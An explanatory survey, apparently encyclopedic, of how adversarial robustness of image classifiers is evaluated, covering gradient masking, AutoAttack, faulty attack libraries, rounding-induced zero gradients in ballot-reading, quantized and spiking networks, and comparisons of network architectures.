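With no limit on the change, an attack can replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack has failed, but that doesn't show how wrong its results are at small budgets. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran two PGD variants without a limit against six published robust models, and both variants failed on at least two of ten images for every model. Pintor and colleagues call those models' evaluations unreliable. Yet for one of the models, by Carmon and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the published robust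 accuracy at 8/255 only from 62.5% to 59.53%. Zero accuracy without a limit doesn't prove that an attack is sound either, since a large enough change ruins the picture even if the gradient is useless.

An attack's success rate should also not fall as ε grows, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. FGSM can break this rule even on an undefended network, as the Inception v3 results showed. A PGD attack with ten steps of 1/255 cannot move a pixel by more than 10/255, so its success rate will stay flat beyond that budget whatever the model. A rising curve is weak evidence that the gradient is guiding the attack, because larger random noise also causes more errors.

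An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack such as FGSM, because it can take the same step and keep the result if later steps find nothing better. This comparison makes sense only on the model that supplies the gradients, since FGSM examples often transfer better to other models. An iterative attack can also beat FGSM and still be weak. Pintor and colleagues retested a defence made of several networks, which its designers had attacked with ten PGD steps, and found that accuracy fell from 48% with ten steps to 0% with 100.

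Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. However, a success rate that stays flat may mean that the attack is stuck. Croce and Hein found that when PGD used a fixed step size, the loss tended to level off below the highest value available.

Finally, transfer attacks and attacks without gradients should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker could run them too. If they do, that suggests masking, but Croce and Hein's results include a false alarm and a missed case. The false alarm was on an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, left the network with 93.97% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left 94.88%. A mathematical proof guarantees the network at least 93.32%, so a better attack could have lowered accuracy by at most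 another 0.65 percentage points.

The check for gradient masking missed one case, a CIFAR-10 network by Kim and Wang. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 61.30% accuracy, and a PGD variant using cross-entropy left 56.64%. The gradient attack was stronger, as expected without masking, but other gradient attacks brought accuracy down to about 35%. The check can also miss masking in randomised models, because attacks without gradients do poorly on them.

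Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their list, and that some of the strongest known defences do not.

### AutoAttack

Many weak evaluations came from poorly chosen settings, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to need no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
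- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and aims at the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, using the gradients of the logits.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients and gets 5,000 tries per image.

The new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), solves the scaling problem that defensive distillation exploited. Its untargeted form is

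DLR = −(Z_y − Z_other) ÷ (Z_first − Z_third)

where Z_y is the true class's logit, Z_other is the highest logit of any other class, and Z_first and Z_third are the largest and third largest logits. For logits of 8, 5 and 2, with the first class correct, DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a network cannot weaken the attack just by becoming more confident. DLR becomes positive when the label is wrong.

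Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than ten points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may come from the choice of images.

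The following table shows the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Madry et al. trained their network on PGD examples. The other three networks are from Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
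| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On Madry's network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly, but not always the same one. FAB caused no additional errors on Xiao's network, whose accuracy stayed at 79.28%.

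No single attack loss is reliable across defences either. Pintor and colleagues measured 99% accuracy on a distilled network under APGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0% with DLR loss. On a defence that rejects suspicious images, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The loss of Xiao's network fluctuates sharply between neighbouring images, which makes any one gradient unreliable. Pintor and colleagues averaged gradients over many nearby points, ran more steps and fixed a fault in the attack code. These changes reduced accuracy to 9% on 100 images, about half the accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set.

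Randomised defences need a modified version of APGD, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They tested nine cases from three papers. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than ten points in seven.

### The same attack in different software

A published attack success rate also depends on which implementation of the attack was used. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with their default settings, allowing at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They scored each implementation against the smallest perturbations that any attack found.

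When perturbation size was measured as the sum of all pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version scored lower because it used five random starting points instead of one, which used up the permitted passes before the search had tried smaller budgets. With a looser limit on passes, it might have done much better. The problem barely showed in the success rates, which were 98.8% for ART and 100% for the original code, because the budget had no cap.

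On ImageNet, the original APGD code was weaker than the version in the AdvLib library, scoring 39.1% against 97% for L∞ changes. The original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR loss by default, which probably accounts for most of the gap. A paper that reports using APGD without naming the loss omits a setting that can greatly affect the result.

Some attack software was faulty. With no limit on how much it could change each image, one attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on an average of only 43% of images across five CIFAR-10 networks, one of which had no defence. The unlimited-budget check exposed a problem in the attack, regardless of the network.

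Pintor and colleagues found a subtler fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last image in the search instead of the best one. If PGD found an adversarial example at step 30 but the model classified the image correctly again by step 50, the software recorded a failure. When they repeated the original evaluations of two defences, this happened on 23% of the images for one and 33% for the other. They fixed the fault with a wrapper that keeps the best image, and wrote automatic tests for five other faults, including zero gradients and searches that stop too early.

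### Diagnosing a compression defence

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to diagnose a suspicious result. It studies defences that compress and reconstruct an ImageNet photograph before classifying it, which is intended to remove the adversarial change. Hyperprior is a neural network trained for compression, and CRDR is another that lets the user adjust how realistic the reconstruction looks. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 images under PGD with 400 steps.

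| Budget | Hyperprior | Hyperprior, attacked with random gradients | JPEG | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.20% | 79.20% | 71.02% | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 2/255 | 79.06% | 79.10% | 1.44% | 19.60% | 36.92% |
| 4/255 | 78.92% | 79.22% | 0.26% | 7.68% | 19.22% |
| 8/255 | 79.18% | 78.74% | 0.02% | 1.52% | 6.46% |
| 16/255 | 77.84% | 76.58% | 0.02% | 0.26% | 1.30% |

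Hyperprior's apparent near-immunity is doubtful, first because its accuracy hardly changes with the budget and even rises slightly between 4/255 and 8/255. For the second column of results, Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector. The attack worked about as well with the random vector, and slightly better at the two largest budgets, so the real gradient was providing no useful information.

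The random-gradient test cannot settle the matter by itself. If a network had no adversarial examples within the budget, a perfect gradient and a random one would fail equally. The attack also needs another source of direction, to find out whether adversarial examples exist. Räber and colleagues tried three such sources with a ResNet-50 classifier, and at 8/255 the results were:

| Source of the gradient | Accuracy with Hyperprior |
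|---|---|
| The whole system, including Hyperprior | 78.72% |
| The classifier alone, with no knowledge of the defence | 27.16% |
| BPDA, treating Hyperprior as if it left the image unchanged | 3.18% |
| BPDA, with a network trained to imitate Hyperprior | 0.02% |

The defence had almost no robustness at this budget. Even an attacker who did not know Hyperprior was in use did far better than one who used its exact gradient.

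Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR is different and that realistic reconstructions give real protection. They point out that CRDR fails at large budgets, which suggests that its gradients work, and that attacks using its true gradient usually do at least as well as those using substitutes. This is reasonable evidence against severe masking, but it does not show that the accuracies measured at smaller budgets are reliable. With high realism at 8/255, accuracy was 24.36% after ten PGD steps, 7.46% after 200 and 6.46% after 400, so doubling the steps from 200 still strengthened the attack.

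The main comparison of defences used a ten-step attack, so it considerably overstates CRDR's robustness. At 8/255, a 400-step attack overturned about 97% of initially correct labels with low realism and 90% with high realism. High realism still helped against the longer attack, but most of the protection was lost in both cases.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers treat AutoAttack and the 2019 checklist as a starting point. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack at several L∞ budgets on 1,024 images and cites the checklist's advice to use varied attacks and confirm that they have converged. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

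A new defence also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed around how that defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents such attacks on thirteen defences and concludes that a claim of improved robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen were less robust than claimed, even though they appeared after the checklist.

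After reviewing nine sources from 2020 to 2026, Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, proposes that evaluators also check for masked gradients before running computationally intensive attacks, test several norms, and report the worst result as well as the average. For randomised defences, Talluri suggests at least 50 random draws. These are one researcher's proposals, but they respond to recent failures. Talluri describes 2025 work in which defences that clean images with diffusion models failed once attackers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. Another 2025 paper found gradient masking in TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, under some training settings.

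Testing a defence with many attacks is not enough if the attacks are designed without taking it into account. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places small trained filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and reports results for PGD, AutoAttack, transfer attacks, Square Attack, BPDA and EOT. Its 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, on a ResNet at 4/255, is a transfer result even though AutoAttack includes white-box attacks, because the attacker knows the classifier but not the filters. The filters are also trained to produce gradients that differ from one another, which could hinder a search for adversarial examples without removing any. The attacks with BPDA and EOT take the filters into account, so they are the relevant tests of whether the defence works.

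## Ballot-reading networks that hid their gradients without a defence

Gradient masking can also appear in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One network still labelled every test image correctly when the attack could change every pixel to any value. The same attack reduced its accuracy to zero when it used a loss that bypasses the softmax.

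### Six networks and two labels

Each image shows one bubble in 40 × 50 greyscale pixels, and the network labels it as marked or blank. The easier of two training sets has 42,679 images of empty and fully filled bubbles. The harder one adds 423,703 artificial "swatches", noise patterns near the threshold at which an optical scanner registers a mark. Real ballots also contain ticks, crosses and faint marks, so a usable network has to handle borderline cases. Networks trained on the easier set were at least 99.9% accurate on plain bubbles, but only 78% to 79% accurate once swatches were included.

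The six models range from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to two transformers, Twins and CaiT, with 56 to 57 million each. ResNet-20, VGG-16 and a small network called SimpleCNN are convolutional. Mahmood and colleagues attacked each model with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, at L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 255/255. They used 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the model had labelled correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

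They ran the attack once with cross-entropy and once with a logit difference, the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. This difference is the numerator of the DLR loss in AutoAttack. They dropped the denominator because it includes the third-largest logit, which does not exist when there are only two classes. The table gives robust accuracy for the convolutional networks.

| Network | Training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
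|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN | Harder | Logit difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Harder | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Harder | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
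| ResNet-20 | Harder | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | Easier | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN | Easier | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Easier | Cross-entropy | 98.4% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Easier | Logit difference | 98.4% | 13.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Easier | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
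| ResNet-20 | Easier | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 sets no real limit on the perturbation, so accuracy should fall to zero. It fell to zero in every case with the logit difference, but in only one of the six cases with cross-entropy. For two networks trained on the harder set, accuracy under cross-entropy rose as the budget grew. ResNet-20 went from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, and VGG-16 from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255.

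With two classes, rounding is the only plausible cause of such large gaps. If the true class's logit leads by L, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−L)), which rises whenever L falls. Cross-entropy and the logit difference therefore rank all images in the same order, and their gradients point the same way. APGD uses the sign of each gradient entry and checks whether the loss has risen, so in exact arithmetic the two attacks would take the same steps from the same starting point.

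The two losses gave nearly identical results for the linear classifier and CaiT. At 4/255, however, Twins, trained on the harder set, had 24.3% accuracy under cross-entropy and 1.1% under the logit difference. Rounding probably affected this transformer too, although Mahmood and colleagues describe it as a problem with the convolutional networks.

Many entries are close to 50% because half the test images are blank. On SimpleCNN at 16/255, the attack made the model read every blank bubble as marked, but never a marked bubble as blank. All six models trained on the harder set had 0% accuracy on blank bubbles at this budget. An attacker who wants to add votes would therefore succeed 100% of the time, although the table suggests 50%.

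### How the gradient rounds to zero

Mahmood and colleagues also ran PGD at a budget of 0.031 and counted how many of 1,000 bubbles had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step. ResNet-20 trained on the easier set had zero gradients for all 1,000 bubbles, while SimpleCNN had them for all 500 marks but no blanks. On the harder set, SimpleCNN had them for 498 marks, and ResNet-20 for 23 marks and 156 blanks. The linear classifier had none.

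They traced the zeros to the softmax by comparing two similar-looking swatches, both of which belong to the "marked" class.

| | First swatch | Second swatch |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "marked" | 49.218 | 18.516 |
| Logit for "blank" | −48.582 | −18.059 |
| Lead of "marked" | 97.800 | 36.575 |
| Exact probability of "blank" | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Gradient as computed | zero | not zero |

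For the first swatch, the softmax adds e^49.218, about 2.4 × 10²¹, to e^−48.582, about 8.0 × 10⁻²². A 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so the sum equals the first term and the probability of "marked" is exactly 1. As in defensive distillation, the loss's derivative for each logit is the predicted probability minus the true label. This is 1 − 1 = 0 for "marked" and the predicted probability itself for "blank", which the computer also rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel.

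The paper's explanation of this last rounding is incomplete. The smallest 32-bit number at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, but the standard also allows less precise numbers down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The value 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ is in that range, so it becomes exactly zero only if the hardware or software discards such numbers, as some do for speed. The gradient then vanishes at a lead of about 87 instead of about 104.

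For the second swatch, the probability of "marked" also rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. But the probability of "blank" doesn't round to 0, so the gradient is small but nonzero, and an attack that uses only the gradient's signs can still work.

Mahmood and colleagues suggest that a shorter number format, which PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on some graphics cards, adds to the problem. It keeps 10 binary digits of precision, compared with 23 in the ordinary 32-bit format. However, both formats have the same number of exponent bits, so the shorter one covers almost the same range and would mainly make the logits less accurate. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which can easily store 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³.

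The logits probably became extreme because the task was easy. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 also trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that would have limited this growth.

### Attacks that never left the starting point

PGD with cross-entropy left the ResNet-20 trained on the harder set with 16.6% accuracy at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. The zero gradients explain why larger budgets didn't reduce accuracy further. If PGD starts where the gradient is zero, it has no direction to follow, whatever the budget. In the separate count, 17.9% of images had a zero gradient at the first step, which is close to the 16.6% accuracy.

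APGD is usually the stronger attack, but at 16/255 it left the same network with 64.7% accuracy. Its first steps are as large as 2ε, so a larger budget moves the image farther at the start. The image may then land where the network is again extremely confident and the gradient is zero, which would explain why accuracy rose with the budget.

The FGSM results for ResNet-20 trained on the easier set are harder to explain. If all 1,000 images have a zero gradient, FGSM should return them unchanged and accuracy should stay at 100%. Yet the reported accuracies are 92.4% at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255, almost the same as for APGD with the logit difference. The FGSM code may have used a random start or a different loss.

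### Masked and robust at the same time

A network with masked gradients can still be hard to fool at small budgets. When ResNet-20 was trained on the easier set, attacks using cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 100% at every budget. Attacks using the logit difference lowered accuracy to 99.5% at 16/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, so the cross-entropy result was nearly right at small budgets but completely wrong at 255/255. The same architecture trained on the harder set had no robustness even at 4/255.

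The models may plausibly be really robust at small budgets, because a filled bubble contains far more ink than a blank one. The evidence is strongest for the linear classifier, which had 100% accuracy at 32/255 when trained on the easier set. A step along the gradient's sign finds the worst change for a linear two-class model, so a stronger attack should not lower that figure much. The deeper networks' accuracies are only upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them.

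Training on swatches made every model except VGG-16 easier to attack. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that borderline images moved the decision boundary closer to ordinary bubbles. VGG-16 became harder to attack, with its accuracy under attack rising from 13.7% to 100% at 8/255, which they tentatively attribute to its architecture.

They also report no apparent connection between a model's size and its robustness. The table gives robust accuracy with the logit difference.

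| Model | Parameters | Harder set, 4/255 | Harder set, 8/255 | Easier set, 16/255 | Easier set, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2,001 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleCNN | 28,818 | 100% | 82.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 92.1% |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins | 56.1 million | 1.1% | 0% | 28.2% | 0% |
| CaiT | 56.7 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |

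Size does not predict the ranking of these six models. The two transformers are almost equally large, yet at 4/255 on the harder set one was fooled on nearly every image and the other on none. This does not show that size has no effect, because the models also differ in architecture and training. Twins trained for 300 epochs on images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, while CaiT trained for 20 epochs at the original size. A fair test would vary the size of one architecture and keep the training the same.

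### Earlier cases in binary networks

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) reported masked gradients in binary networks in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*. Mahmood and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to observe masked gradients in classifiers without a defence. Binary networks restrict every weight to −1 or 1 to save memory and computation, and some also restrict the activations, which are the values passed between layers, in the same way.

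The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 20-step PGD. In the last column, the attack multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |
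| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |

Without rescaling, the most restricted VGG-16 seemed more robust than most adversarially trained networks, although its training included no defence. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the binary networks more often than white-box PGD did. Random restarts helped only partly.

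Binary weights do not always cause masking. On ImageNet, designers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors between layers. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in such networks, and ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. The scale of the logits therefore seems to matter more than the number of bits per weight. The ballot study extends the finding to networks with ordinary weights, so its claim to be first can hold only for those.

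### Choosing the scale of the logits

An attack that rescales the logits needs a suitable scaling constant. If the logits are too large, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero, and if they are too small, the gradient shrinks too. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a constant that minimizes the worst-case rounding error and recalculated it at every step.

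While the network still labels the image correctly, the method rescales the logits so that the top one leads the second by t. The value of t is the one that maximizes t × (1 − p), where p is the top class's probability. With two classes, 1 − p is 1/(1 + e^t), and the best t is about 1.28. For the first ballot swatch, this would shrink the lead from 97.8 to 1.28 and raise the probability of "blank" from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ to about 22%.

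Yu and colleagues tested 30 defended networks with 100-step PGD, comparing loss functions. On one CIFAR-10 network, rescaling lowered accuracy from 79.12% under ordinary cross-entropy to 40.12%, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. On the other 29, it lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 3.81 points. Severe masking was rare among these networks, but ordinary cross-entropy overstated the robustness of all 30, usually only slightly.

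Rounding may not explain all of the smaller differences. With more than two classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which would alter the attack's direction even in exact arithmetic. Running the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects. The exact constant mattered little, since an earlier version that fixed t at 1 gave results within 0.2 points of the new method on every network.

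### Networks that round their own values

In the ballot networks, the rounding happened when the attack computed its gradient. A quantized network also rounds its own weights or activations, usually to 8 bits or fewer, so that it can run on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, which can make a quantized network look resistant to gradient attacks. The paper adds that transfer attacks often work better on quantized models than on full-precision ones.

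Measurements suggest the effect depends on how coarse the rounding is. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of brain activity. An 8-bit version had 22.57% accuracy under a direct attack and 22.78% under adversarial examples made on the full-precision version. The direct attack was slightly stronger, as expected when the gradients work.

Coarser rounding gave less clear results in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025). 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than 32-bit networks at small budgets but lost it faster as the budget grew. The paper attributes the advantage at small budgets partly to distorted gradients. Adversarial patches made on a 32-bit network still worked on the quantized ones, which fits this explanation. But the patches might also have worked because a patch changes one area of the picture heavily enough to survive rounding that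 removes fainter changes.

### Spiking networks and borrowed gradients

Spiking networks have no usable gradient because each neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps and outputs 1 if the total crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training replaces the derivative of this jump with a smooth curve called a surrogate gradient. An attacker must also choose a surrogate, which serves the same purpose as the stand-in that BPDA uses.

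Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how much this choice matters in *Attacking the Spike*, which shares two authors with the ballot paper. They ran APGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that an undefended spiking VGG-16 had classified correctly. At a budget of 0.031, the attack succeeded on 94.6% of the images when its gradient came from a surrogate based on the arctangent, and on 17.4% when it came from one called fast sigmoid, with the network unchanged.

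No surrogate worked best in every test. Attacks using a piecewise exponential surrogate succeeded on 19.6% of images in that CIFAR-10 test but on 100% against two spiking networks on ImageNet. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds. It warns that the usual practice of reusing the training surrogate can make a network seem more secure than it is.

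A gradient of normal size does not rule out masking. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNets, a type of spiking network, resisted attack about as well as several defended ones. It attributes this to gradients with many zero entries and checks their size to rule out masking. But the networks trained on single-step attacks had gradients of normal size that pointed in directions that did not help the attacker. Xu and colleagues also attacked a SEW-ResNet on CIFAR-10, and their success rate at a perturbation budget of 0.031 ranged from 64.3% to 93.0% depending on the surrogate.

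### A detector that kept reporting objects

*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) reports a stranger pattern in EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that draws labelled boxes around objects in photographs. The attack lowers the network's total confidence in its boxes, which normally makes the boxes disappear. The table shows how many detections the network lost and how far its mean average precision fell. This measure of accuracy requires a box to have both the right position and the right label.

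| Attack | Budget | Detections lost | Precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Under the ten-step attack at 8/255, EMS-YOLO still produced 71% as many boxes as before, but nearly all of them were wrong. A non-spiking detector lost 99.6% of its detections under the same attack. The attack's apparent success rate on EMS-YOLO therefore depends heavily on whether one counts missing boxes or lost precision.

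Kang and Baek argue that masking does not explain this. Adversarial examples made using other detectors had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas masking often makes transfer attacks look stronger than white-box ones. An attack aimed at the neurons' internal totals changed the results only on EMS-YOLO, and more PGD steps removed more boxes. They take these results as evidence that the gradients carry useful information.

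These arguments and the collapse in precision make a complete loss of gradient unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against partial masking. The attack tries to remove boxes, and it did this less well at a larger budget and much better with more steps, as a poorly guided search would. The failed transfers are also weak evidence, since Xu and colleagues found that adversarial examples generally transfer poorly between spiking and non-spiking networks.

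Kang and Baek tested only one detector that behaved this way and left the full AutoAttack suite to future work. That suite includes Square Attack, whose results would not depend on the choice of surrogate.

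## Network families and sizes compared under one attack

The ballot study could not isolate the effect of size, because its six models also differed in architecture and training. Comparisons on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 often have the same problem. Without adversarial training, networks of any family usually have about 0% robust accuracy at the standard budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Differences between architectures appear with adversarial training, but changing the training recipe can affect robust accuracy as much as changing the architecture.

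### Eighteen networks from seven families

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. Photographs that a network misclassified without an attack were left out for that network. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an eight-layer design from 2012, to NASNet, which a search algorithm designed in 2017.

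With random targets, FGSM succeeded on fewer than 3% of images at every budget tested, and larger budgets lowered its success rate. The basic iterative method, with its budget set by binary search, succeeded almost every time on all 18 networks. These success rates are too close to 0% or 100% to be useful for ranking the network families.

Su and colleagues therefore compared how much the iterative attack had to change the images. For the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, they fitted the line

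mean L∞ change = 0.029 × ln(error rate without an attack) + 0.062

The table uses this formula for five of the six, assuming pixel values range from 0 to 1, and gives the results in brightness steps.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Change on the fitted line (steps out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 56.9% | 9.6 |
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 71.1% | 6.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.6 million | 77.8% | 4.7 |
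| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56.1 million | 80.4% | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 88.9 million | 82.7% | 2.8 |

AlexNet, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are almost the same size, but on this line attacks on AlexNet need changes two to two and a half times as large as attacks on the other two. Su and colleagues found that networks of different sizes in the same family had similar robustness, and concluded that architecture matters more than size. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, attacks on deeper networks needed slightly larger L∞ changes.

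The effect of family is hard to separate from the effect of accuracy here, because the older families are also less accurate. But low accuracy alone does not protect a network. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, was one of the easiest to attack, although its clean accuracy of 59.1% is close to AlexNet's.

The fitted line also cannot extend far beyond the networks of 2018. It reaches zero at a clean accuracy of about 88%, which would mean that fooling the network requires no change to the image. But the best ordinary ImageNet classifier listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 91.0% accuracy.

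MobileNet-0.50-160 also shows how a success rate can reverse a ranking. When Su and colleagues required the C&W attack to give the target's logit a lead of 40, the attack almost never succeeded on this network. Typical logit size differs between networks, so a fixed lead is harder to reach on some than on others, regardless of how easily their labels change.

The success of transfer attacks also depended on network family. With an untargeted iterative attack at a budget of 0.3, adversarial examples transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths and within the DenseNet and VGG families. Transfer to other families was often much weaker, except for examples made on VGG networks. Some of the drop may come from cropping or padding, which the researchers used when the two networks took different image sizes.

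### Budgets that hide a difference

Suppose that the smallest successful change is spread evenly between 0 and 20 brightness steps for the images on network A, and between 0 and 6 on network B. The averages are 10 and 3, close to the fitted values for AlexNet and NASNet. A perfect attack would then have these success rates:

| Budget (steps out of 255) | Success on A | Success on B | Difference (points) |
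|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5% | 16.7% | 11.7 |
| 6 | 30% | 100% | 70 |
| 12 | 60% | 100% | 40 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At 0.1 steps nearly every attack fails, and a test on a few hundred images could easily miss the difference between A and B. At 20 steps every attack succeeds. Only tests at budgets in between show that A needs changes more than three times as large as B does.

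The useful range of budgets also depends on training. A budget of 4/255 or 8/255 can show differences between adversarially trained networks, but ordinarily trained ones have usually all failed by then. In an early copy of the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. A larger or smaller version could hardly score differently at that budget.

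### Transformers against convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so each value in its first layers depends on a small area. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and combines them through self-attention, where the result for each patch can depend on every other patch. In 2021, Shao and colleagues concluded that convolutions may reduce adversarial robustness and that transformer-like designs help secure it.

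Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that such comparisons set a transformer with 86 million parameters against a ResNet-50 with 25 million, and that the networks were trained differently. They instead compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a smaller transformer with 22 million parameters, and trained each for 100 epochs. Clean ImageNet accuracy was 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

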